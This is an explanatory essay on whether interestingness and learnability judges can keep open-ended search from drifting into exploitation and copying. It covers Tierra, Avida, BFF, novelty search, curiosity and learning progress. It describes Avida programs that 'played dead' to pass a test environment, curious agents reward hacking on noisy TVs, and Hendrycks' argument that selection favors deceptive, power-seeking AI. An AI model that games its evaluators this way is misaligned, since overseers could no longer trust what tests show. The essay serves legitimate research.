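# Can judgments of interestingness and learnability keep open-ended search from drifting toward exploitation and copying?

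## What open-ended search is, and how it can drift

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. Those things can be images, robot controllers, computer programs, mathematical conjectures or practice tasks for a learning system. The idea is modeled on biological evolution and comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers evolve populations of programs and simulated creatures in computers. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) compare life on Earth to a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. An ordinary optimization program, by contrast, is finished once it reaches an answer.

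Most open-ended systems share one loop. The program picks an earlier result from an archive and alters it by random mutation, by mixing it with another entry, or by asking a language model to rewrite it. A selection step, which may be a rule or a judge, then decides whether to add the new candidate to the archive, where it can become the parent of later ones. Some systems use a living population instead of an archive, and selection can also happen earlier in the loop, when the program picks parents. Selection decisions compound because the program can build later candidates from one it accepted by mistake, and it loses everything that might have descended from one it rejected.

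### Why the goal goes and selection stays

The case for removing the goal rests on stepping stones, the intermediate results that can lead to something better. A conventional evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate by its closeness to the goal, but good stepping stones often do not resemble the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, which any measure of distance from freedom would penalize. They call such a measure deceptive. Similarly, the first computer ran on vacuum tubes, and Stanley and Lehman stress in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the tubes came out of work with no connection to computing.

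Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the claim with six images from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. They made each image the target of an automated search that used the same evolutionary algorithm and image encoding but replaced human choice with a score for resemblance to the target. The best-known image, a skull, had emerged on the website after 74 generations, from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. When the skull was the target, none of 20 runs came close to it in 30,000 generations, even with ten times as many candidates in each generation. A visitor had bred an image of an eye in 12 generations, but only one of 20 runs found it, after 4,840 generations. The search reached the two simplest images in more than half of the runs,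 but with encodings two to four times as large as the originals.

One could object that the resemblance score was crude, but Woolley and Stanley reply that a more accurate one would have done worse, because it would have penalized the crescent and the dish more heavily. It seems harder to answer the objection that Picbreeder's visitors never had to produce a skull. Any appealing picture would have counted as a success, and the skull became a target only because somebody had already found it. So the experiment is good evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to stepping stones, but much weaker evidence that a search without a goal would find any particular thing.

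A search without a goal still needs a way to choose what to keep. Visitors to Picbreeder chose by clicking. Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before. A search that kept everything would be overwhelmed by worthless results, because most spaces contain an endless supply of them. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a robot simulation that can go on generating jittery, erratic strategies almost forever, all of them new and none of them interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, makes the same point about mathematics, where a machine could enumerate true statements. He argues that as generation becomes easy, selection becomes the bottleneck.

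### Fitness capture

A search adapts to whatever its selection step rewards, so it can drift toward what gets selected or copied instead of what its designers wanted. "Fitness capture" is shorthand here for this drift, because the field has no standard term. The drift takes two forms, exploitation and replication, and an invented example can show both.

Suppose a program searches for new recipes. It takes a recipe from its archive, changes something, and sends the result to an automatic critic. The critic gives points for unusual ingredients because its designers noticed that good cookbooks mention them. After a few hundred rounds, the top recipes in the archive are inedible combinations of saffron, truffle and sea urchin. This is exploitation, which means scoring well through a flaw in the selection step without having the quality the designers wanted to detect.

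Suppose we replace the critic with an accurate test that admits any edible recipe. The archive starts with ten flatbreads and ten layer cakes, and every recipe has the same chance of becoming a parent. Nine in ten random changes to a flatbread leave something edible, but only three in ten changes to a layer cake do. Flatbreads therefore multiply three times as fast per recipe, and the growth compounds. By the time the cakes have doubled to twenty, the flatbreads have on average grown by a factor of 2³, to eighty. This is replication, which means spreading by making copies or near-copies of what already exists. Each flatbread passes because it really is edible, so a designer who inspected them one at a time would find nothing to reject.

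A more careful critic would help against exploitation but would do little about the flatbreads. Limiting those would take a test that compares each new recipe with the rest of the archive, or a cap on how many descendants one kind of recipe can have.

Exploitation is better documented than copying. Lehman et al. report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that researchers who run evolution inside computers often discover that they asked for something far from what they intended. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) repeat the stock example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

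### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The recipe critic relied on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities.

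The mechanism is statistical. Among ordinary cases a decent proxy rises and falls with the real quality. Selection, however, takes the cases with the highest scores, and those are not ordinary. Let *G* be the true goal, *M* the proxy score, and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes what happens when one keeps only the cases above an ever higher threshold of *M*:

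- If *G* has the heavier tail, so that extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the high scorers really are good and further optimization still pays.
- As the tail of *ξ* grows heavier relative to that of *G*, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers sinks toward zero, and optimization becomes useless.
- With a heavier error tail still, the correlation turns negative, and pushing *M* higher lowers the expected value of *G*.

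So the law is conditional. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization, and that the way to find out whether one does is to validate it under the selection pressure it will face.

That validation is less likely to hold in open-ended search. The search generates enormous numbers of candidates, which takes it far into the tails of the distribution, and it varies them until they fall outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Each round also starts from the winners of earlier rounds, so it inherits their errors. Dropping the goal doesn't solve the problem, because the selection rule then serves as the measure. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) apply Goodhart's law to novelty measures, which an agent can satisfy with a stream of superficially different but trivial solutions.

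### Two proposed protections

A task or result is learnable if a given learner or observer can get better at it with experience. A common measure of learnability is learning progress, the recent change in the learner's success. For example, a simulated robot might practice four tasks. Its success at stacking two blocks has risen from 20 to 35 percent in the past hour, so that task shows progress. Its success at walking through a wall stays at 0 percent because the task is impossible, at rolling a ball stays at 99 percent because the robot has mastered it, and at calling coin flips stays at 50 percent because there is no pattern to learn. A filter on learning progress is meant to exclude impossible tasks, mastered tasks and pure noise, so it keeps block stacking and drops the other three. What the filter keeps changes as the learner improves, so block stacking also drops out when the robot's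 success reaches 99 percent.

A learnability filter still lets trivial tasks through. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement might take a little practice, so the agent would show some progress on each one. Learnability therefore only partly protects against copying. It rules out exact copies of mastered tasks, which offer nothing more to learn, but it can let near-copies through.

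The second criterion, interestingness, is supposed to close that gap by excluding trivial variations. Something is interesting if people would judge it both new and worth pursuing. No one has a formula for this, so the recent proposal is to use a model judge, a trained AI model that decides whether something is interesting, new or good. The rationale is that large language models are trained on what people write about the things that excite or bore them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further and expect such models to vary the candidates as well as select among them.

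A model that judges interestingness is still a proxy for human judgment. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that models of interestingness may diverge from human values, and that a search guided by them could produce artifacts that are novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. This divergence can partly be measured, and Gangloff has done so for theorems. He used Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. A language model that read only the theorem statements ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield in about 76 percent of pairs. Ranking by the ratio of proof length to statement length, one of the hand-picked proxies in use, did so in about 69 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

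Those numbers are respectable, but they come from theorems that people wrote for their own reasons. They measure how well a judge agrees with people before a search starts generating theorems to raise the judge's score. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to that agreement afterward.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended AI involves a tradeoff between control and creativity. On their view, responding to drift by tightening the selection step until nothing unwanted gets through would make the search less creative.

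In ordinary directed search, experimenters reward something close to what they want. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce good things. The paper's main example is evolution, treated as though its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded organisms for surviving and reproducing, which on its face has nothing to do with intelligence, but intelligence emerged anyway. Humans then stopped putting reproduction first, as birth control shows. In the paper's account, much of what people value, such as justice, love and intellectual life, depends on that departure. AI safety research usually treats a gap between a system's incentives and its behavior as the failure to prevent, but in this example most of the value came from that gap.

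They also compare two societies pursuing the same technology. In the first, scientists study what they like and publish everything, including work on better weapons. In the second, a central agency assigns topics and restricts what researchers share, and progress probably stalls. On this view, designing an open-ended system is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

Ecoffet and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from biology, and it is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. Cane toads released in Australia wrecked ecosystems and failed to solve the problem they were meant to solve. The paper reports no experiment, and Ecoffet and colleagues say they have "few confident recommendations". Sheth and colleagues have since restated the tension more starkly,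 as a trilemma in which speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximized, but they also argue for the trade-off without measuring it.

Still, the argument applies to the loop. A judge strict enough to keep out the saffron and the flatbreads might also have rejected the crescent and the dish that led to the skull, while a lenient judge would keep those stepping stones along with the junk. Tests of learnability and interestingness are meant to reject the junk and keep the stepping stones, and whether they succeed depends on how the system is built. Three questions help compare these systems.

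Open-ended search systems differ in what determines which candidates continue. In some, nobody chooses, and whatever copies itself persists. Others use a formula, a learner's measured progress, human judgment, or a model judge. Knowing which method a system uses shows where it relies on a proxy, and therefore what can be exploited.

How easily a search drifts depends partly on how much the candidates can shape what the judge sees. A judge that reads recipes without tasting the dishes will score a persuasive description as highly as a good dish, so selection will favor whichever is easier to produce. Programs that write their own logs or reports have especially many ways to influence the judge. A simulator that measures behavior directly leaves fewer, though candidates can still exploit its bugs.

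*Is there an outside check?* An outside check is a test of results that neither the search nor its judge can influence, such as a proof checker, or ratings from people who do not know which system produced each result. Without one, a rising score could mean either that the results are improving or that the search is getting better at exploiting the judge. The check also has to test for the failure in question. A proof checker can verify whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but a search could fill an archive with valid theorems that no mathematician would want, and only human readers could detect that. Their ratings remain an outside check only while the search does not use them to select results.

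## Tierra, Avida and self-copying programs: evolution with no judge of interest

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which a program could persist only by copying itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that he hoped to set off a burst of diversity like the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared within a geologically short time. He therefore left out any rule about what the programs should become. He thought selection by criteria a programmer fixes in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection".

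### How Tierra works

Tierra runs inside a simulated computer, partly so that its programs cannot escape and spread like viruses. They share a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray calls the soup. He wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce:

1. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
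2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, a short loop that copies its instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which turns the new block into a separate program with its own simulated processor. The parent then returns to step 2.

Tierran programs refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by number. A jump instruction comes with a short string of zeros and ones, and the system moves execution to the nearest complementary string within a set distance. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind when their shapes fit together. A program cannot write into another program's block of memory, but it can read or run the instructions there.

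The operating system gives each program a short turn on the processor. When the soup is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up whenever it executes an instruction that produces an error, so the oldest and most faulty programs tend to go first. Ray told his university's magazine, Messenger, that without the reaper there would be no room for new programs.

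Variation comes from errors that Ray added on purpose. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, flips other bits at a slower background rate, and occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrong.

Nobody judges the programs, though Ray's settings still influence which ones spread. If every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. The advantage disappears if turns are proportional to program length.

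### A parasite from one flipped bit

The ancestor's copy procedure starts with the pattern 1100, and the pattern 1110 marks the end of the whole program. A single flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. The mutant then measures itself only up to the start of its copy procedure, calculates its length as 45, and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copy procedure.

That offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls the missing procedure, the system looks nearby for a matching pattern and may find one in a neighbor, whose code then copies the short program. Ray calls such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They do not harm their hosts directly, but they compete with them for memory and copy faster because they are shorter. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure,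 so their calls fail and the reaper removes them because of the errors. The hosts then recover, and the cycle repeats.

Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite could coexist with one of these resistant hosts. Ray also found programs he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure keeps control and loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so that processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on.

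Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In this population, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only when a similar program was next to them in memory, because each relied on its neighbor to pass execution along. A 27-instruction program then spread by settling between two of these cooperators and capturing the processor as it passed between them. According to Lehman et al., Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

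### Damage or invention?

The ancestor had one designed ability, copying itself without help, and the parasites lost it. Selection didn't preserve the ability because a program could do without it as long as some neighbor still had it. A designer who valued self-sufficiency would have considered Tierra a failure within a few million instructions.

The parasites were arguably also the source of nearly everything that followed, since the immune hosts, the hyper-parasites and the cooperators all arose in populations that parasites had changed. Ray's experiments give this reading some support. He started a soup with 20 host programs of different lengths, turned mutation off, and found that only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. This compares only two runs, but it suggests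 that parasites can stop the fastest copiers from crowding out the rest.

Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, grants that systems like Tierra can keep producing successful new programs, but calls the innovations mostly "more-of-the-same", such as better optimized code. He wants individuals that can evolve ways to sense and affect new aspects of their surroundings, but Tierra's programs have few ways to interact. He also recalls Nils Barricelli's artificial-life model from the 1950s, in which numbers reproduced and mutated. Barricelli saw that they would remain numbers however long the model ran.

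Taylor's criticism seems right about Tierra. The parasites brought real variety, but every innovation in Ray's account is a way to copy more efficiently, to use another program's copying code, or to prevent other programs from doing so. This is to be expected when programs are selected only for how well they copy themselves.

### Avida pays for other work

Avida is a later system of the same type, also started from a handwritten self-copying program. Experimenters can reward a program for performing logical operations on numbers by running it faster, so that it reproduces faster. Lehman et al. recount an experiment in which Richard Lenski and colleagues used such rewards to study complex functions. The hardest was EQU, a test of whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, EQU evolved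 by way of a mutation that halved the program's fitness.

Comparing two numbers did not in itself help a program copy itself. Lenski and colleagues let programs copy faster if they made the comparison, and programs that could do it evolved.

In another study, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and improvements in copying speed confused the results. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

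Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, in effect "playing dead", as Lehman et al. describe it. They looked harmless in the test but copied quickly in the main population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because some programs performed the speed-enhancing tasks only part of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could later speed up in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking actual copying rates along each line of descent. While the experiment ran, he removed any program that would have out-copied its ancestors.

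This is exploitation in a system where nothing could plan a deception. The test only had to differ from ordinary conditions in a way that programs could respond to, and selection kept the ones that did. It also shows that candidates can influence a judge's evidence without access to its code, because that evidence consists entirely of their behavior during the test.

Lehman et al. also describe an experiment in which the mutation rate could evolve. The researchers expected better results, but selection drove the rate to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages without them did better in the short run but could then no longer adapt. A search that rewards only immediate reproductive success can therefore eliminate the mutations it needs to produce anything new.

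### Copiers from random code

Ray and the makers of Avida began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying would appear without such a program. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Their main language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and two of those copy a byte from one place to another.

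In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result as one program. Code and data occupy the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. The system never adds, removes or scores programs.

In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most copiers came from programs modifying themselves and each other, and few from a starting string that happened to copy itself.

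Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised that conclusion in *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 paper. The earlier work could detect a copier only after it had spread. The new detector runs a program repeatedly beside random strings and checks whether its bytes survive. With pairwise interaction, the first copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Uniformly random strings took about 29 million, but random strings in which half of the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, though a copier needs it to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

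A takeover reduces diversity. In one run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave each of the soup's bytes, about 8 million in all, a unique label, and copies kept the original's label. Without a takeover, the number of labels settles at around 3 million, but in this run it dropped suddenly and a few labels came to dominate.

They detected takeovers with a measure they call high-order entropy. For a string *x* of length *n*, it is

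*H*(*x*) − *K*(*x*)/*n*

where *H* is the entropy of the individual bytes, which is high when many values are about equally common, and *K* is the length of the shortest description of the whole string. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so they used the size of the compressed soup instead. Random noise scores near zero because it has high entropy but does not compress. A soup full of copies of one varied program scores high, because its bytes are varied but the whole compresses to very little.

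This measure of complexity detects copiers well, but it would be a very bad criterion for what to keep. The score jumps when the soup fills with copies, so using it to judge interestingness would reward replication.

Diversity isn't always lost so completely. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed the programs on a two-dimensional grid and let them interact only with near neighbors, copiers spread more slowly and several variants coexisted and competed. On a grid of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of copiers succeeded one another. An early group copied through the processor's stack and formed a small ecosystem, until programs using a more efficient memory-copy instruction replaced it.

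In other systems, a trivial function can take over. Walter Fontana let mathematical functions act on each other at random, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that his populations often converged on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This function produces another identity function when applied to itself, and some experimenters banned it.

Self-copying programs did not arise in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, none arose in billions of executions, although a handwritten one often took over when the experimenters added it. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, which is probably too long to arise by chance.

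### Would values spread by the same rule?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are subject to this kind of selection. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how much each variant spreads. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from the code, data and ideas behind old ones, and some spread much further than others. Traits that help a system spread should therefore become common whether or not anyone wants them. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favor systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power.

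Selection acts on values as it does on other traits. Suppose some systems refuse profitable but harmful work, and systems without this scruple leave 5 percent more successors each round. The ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous systems then grows by a factor of 1.05 per round. If the unscrupulous ones start at 1 percent of the population, they reach half after about 94 rounds and 99 percent after another 94. This happens even if no system wants to spread. The scruple disappears because systems that have it leave fewer successors and nothing offsets that disadvantage, much as the parasites lost their copy procedure.

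The most direct reply is that people choose which AI systems to copy. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is therefore closer to domestication, since people can look ahead and may prefer docility, as dog breeders did. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Their reply seems right, but it depends on how well people choose. Ofria had a clear goal and full control of the environment, yet for a while he bred programs that passed his test and copied quickly elsewhere.

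Exact copying of software can keep a value from losing out to variants, but only where systems cannot rewrite one another and developers do not change the value themselves, which they may do whenever they retrain a model. Tierra had copying errors only because Ray added them, but he found that evolution could continue without them once parasites were common, because parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs. BFF needed no random mutation either.

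A trait that reduces fitness can also survive if losing it would damage something the organism needs. Lehman et al. describe an experiment with Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, in which organisms could release a molecule that benefited their neighbors. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty for making the molecule, most populations quickly stopped. Some consistently kept making it, even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for the molecule often overlapped with genes for essential metabolism, so a mutation that removed the molecule's genes usually destroyed the metabolic genes too.

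This is perhaps the best illustration of anchoring a value, which would require tying the value to something the system needs in order to be copied. However, the overlap in Aevol was an accident of those genomes, and nobody has shown how to produce one for honesty or concern for people. None of these experiments involved anything like a value, so they support Hendrycks's argument about the mechanism but provide little evidence of how strong that mechanism would be among AI systems.

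### Where a judge could intervene

Ray's system saved each new type of program to an archive on disk once it had copied itself reliably, and within several days the archive held more than 29,000 types. If a judge of interestingness deleted the dull ones, the archive would be better to read, but the soup would not change, because its programs do not descend from the copies on disk.

Ray explains that in any computer model of evolution, whatever does the copying determines what counts as fitness. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm copies the candidates itself, so its programmer can choose any fitness criterion. In Tierra the programs do the copying, and Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that such systems "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes".

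A judge would need control over something that copying requires, such as processor time, memory or permission to divide. Avida's rewards worked because they came as processor time. Knierim and colleagues intervened directly in copying. They tracked how programs built longer strings by copying together bytes that had not been copied together before, and limited how many layers of these combinations could accumulate. When an interaction exceeded the limit, the system canceled it and restored both programs. Copiers still appeared, somewhat later under strict limits, but they no longer took over.

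The control also has to block every route to exploitation. Tierra's memory protection stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's code, which is how the parasites reproduced.

Once a judge controls copying, programs compete to satisfy it, which leads to the problem Ofria had with his test. He solved it by measuring copying speed in the population itself, which he could do because speed was exactly what he wanted to limit. A judge of interestingness cannot do the same because it relies on a proxy.

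## Novelty search, curiosity and learning progress: criteria written as formulas

The oldest proxies for interestingness are formulas that need no judgment from a person or a language model. They measure how much a result differs from earlier ones, how badly the system predicted it, or how much the system learned from it. A persuasive description of a result doesn't change its score, but each formula gives high scores to some results that nobody would want.

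### Novelty search

Novelty search scores a candidate by how far its behavior lies from that of earlier candidates. The designer first chooses a behavior space, a set of measurements describing what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, these might be the two coordinates of the place where it stops. Lehman and Stanley then define the novelty of a candidate *x* as its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbors in that space:

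*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)]

The neighbors *μ*₁ to *μₖ* come from the current population and the archive. The program breeds from the highest scorers and archives any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold, so a behavior stops scoring well once the search has found it a few times. Lehman and Stanley expect this to push the search toward complexity. For example, the first controllers for a two-legged robot all make it fall over, and falling in a new way earns a high score. Once the search has found the different ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

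They tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. Goal-directed search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for stopping where no earlier robot had. In the easier maze, both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 candidates on average and goal-directed search needed 56,334. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3, and random selection of parents in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better there than selecting at random. Novelty search used the goal only to decide when to stop, so reaching it is a fair independent test of the method.

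Novelty search's success in the maze depended heavily on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could wander into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the goal-directed search. A robot that left the maze at a slightly different angle from its parent stopped somewhere new, so a near-copy could score as well as a robot that had learned to get around a corner. Novelty search works well when trivial differences run out quickly, as they do in a closed maze, but nothing comparable limits such differences between programs or recipes.

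The designer also judges what matters when choosing the behavior space. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route, instead of once at the end, did not significantly change the results. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places then counted as the same.

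### A minimal criterion

One remedy is minimal criteria novelty search, which rewards a candidate's novelty only if the candidate meets a basic requirement. In the maze with missing walls, for example, a designer could require robots to stop inside the original boundary, so wandering off would earn no reward. In two maze experiments, this variant found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search.

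*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to mazes and maze-solving agents that evolved together. A single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes.

A minimal criterion excludes candidates that are new only because they are broken. It does not exclude the flatbreads in the earlier recipe example, because they were all edible. It can also eliminate stepping stones, because a candidate that fails the criterion leaves no descendants.

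### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior led to reward, so it acts as the selection step. A curious agent also trains a model to predict what it will observe next and earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Errors should be largest in places the agent has rarely visited, so the reward should lead it to them.

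Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

*r* = ‖*f*(*x*, *a*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖²

Here *x* is the current observation, *a* the agent's action and *x*′ the next observation. The function *φ* condenses an image into features, and *f* predicts the features of the next image. They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. With one choice of features, the agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. The agents also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

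Those scores are an outside check, but they may overstate how well curiosity works. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well partly because game designers arrange levels so that players who seek out new things also make progress.

The method fails when the next observation is random, because even a perfect model keeps making errors and the reward never fades. The usual illustration is a noisy television showing unpredictable images, which an agent might watch forever.

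Burda and colleagues built a maze to demonstrate that random changes can distract a curious agent, a problem they had not seen in their game experiments. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent received a reward only for reaching the farthest one. Agents without curiosity never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The distraction was therefore not always permanent, at least when reaching the goal also earned a reward.

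A noisy television is harder to filter out when the agent can change the channel. One way to learn features is to train a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. These features tend to leave out anything the agent cannot affect, so they can filter out some kinds of noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this protection fails when the agent has a remote control. An agent that can produce randomness can reward itself without learning anything, so *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes television-watching as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed reward.

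The television does not have to be truly random, because a pattern too complicated for the agent's model produces the same permanent error. *BAMDP Shaping* also discusses a bonus that would ignore a television switching among a few preset images but could trap the agent in front of one showing an infinite series of new images. Novelty search has the same weakness in a maze without walls.

### Learning progress

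An early solution was to reward improvement instead of error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts that his curiosity systems of 1990 rewarded prediction errors and that he switched to rewarding the predictor's improvements in 1991. In its simplest form, learning progress on a task is

*LP*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − *τ*) − *E*(*t*)

where *E*(*t*) is the learner's average error at time *t* and *τ* is the interval between measurements. For a task with a success rate *S* instead of an error, the equivalent is *S*(*t*) − *S*(*t* − *τ*).

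The error has two parts, *E*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) + *N*, where *R* is the part that better predictions could remove and *N* is the constant part caused by randomness. A reward for prediction error equals *R*(*t*) + *N*, so it never falls below *N*. In learning progress *N* cancels, which leaves *R*(*t* − *τ*) − *R*(*t*), so noise adds nothing to the reward. Mastered and impossible tasks also score zero, because the error on them isn't changing.

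The cancellation is exact only on average. Suppose a learner guesses 100 coin flips, then another 100, and compares its success rates. The true rate is 50 percent both times, but the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Some versions of learning progress use the absolute value of the difference, so the learner also returns to tasks it is forgetting. In those versions, the coin would show nearly 6 points of false progress on average. Longer measurements reduce this error but use up practice time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a new exploration method based on learning progress, still calls robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem.

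The formula also limits how much reward a single task can yield. Learning progress summed over successive intervals equals the error at the start minus the error at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel. A task therefore can't yield more reward than its initial error, however long the learner practices. But each new task has its own initial error, so an endless supply of slightly different tasks can yield reward forever. The same issue arises in language-model training that rewards one model for writing problems another can learn from.

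### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later extended the idea from prediction to compression. Data can have a short description only if they contain some regularity. Newton's law of gravity, for example, makes it possible to encode a great many observations of falling objects in few bits. In Schmidhuber's scheme, an agent stores its entire history *h* and keeps improving a program that compresses it. When an improvement shortens the encoding from *C*_old(*h*) to *C*_new(*h*) bits, the agent's reward is the number of bits saved:

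*r* = *C*_old(*h*) − *C*_new(*h*)

He calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe them briefly, and defines interestingness as the rate at which that beauty increases. A dark room is boring because the compressor has already found its one regularity, and a screen of white noise is boring because it has none. The measure depends on the observer and on the moment. Someone who has just heard a song ten times has nothing left to learn from it, while a song in a completely unfamiliar style may seem like noise.

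Because the measure covers the whole history, it can reward connections that a single-task score would miss. For example, a new observation may reveal a rule that shortens the description of many earlier observations.

A reward for compression progress still seems open to exploitation. Schmidhuber notes that the digits of π look random to a statistical predictor, though a short program generates all of them. An agent could fill its history with the output of a short program it had not yet identified, then find the program and collect a reward for nearly every bit of that output, repeating this with a different program each time. The compression would be genuine, but the agent would learn only about puzzles it had set itself. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps an agent predict the future and solve other tasks, and that assumption would fail for these puzzles.

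### Does past progress predict more progress?

These measures of progress give a score only after the learner has done the work, but a search has to decide beforehand which tasks deserve the effort. In a recent preprint, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask when past progress is a sign of more to come.

They consider a string of bits and the shortest program that can output it within a given number of steps. As the limit on steps rises, shorter programs become usable, and the length of the shortest one falls in a series of drops. Each drop corresponds to a regularity that took more computing to exploit. If the search has reached level *t* and the last drop came at level *m*, the probability of another drop is roughly

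2^−(*t* − *m*)

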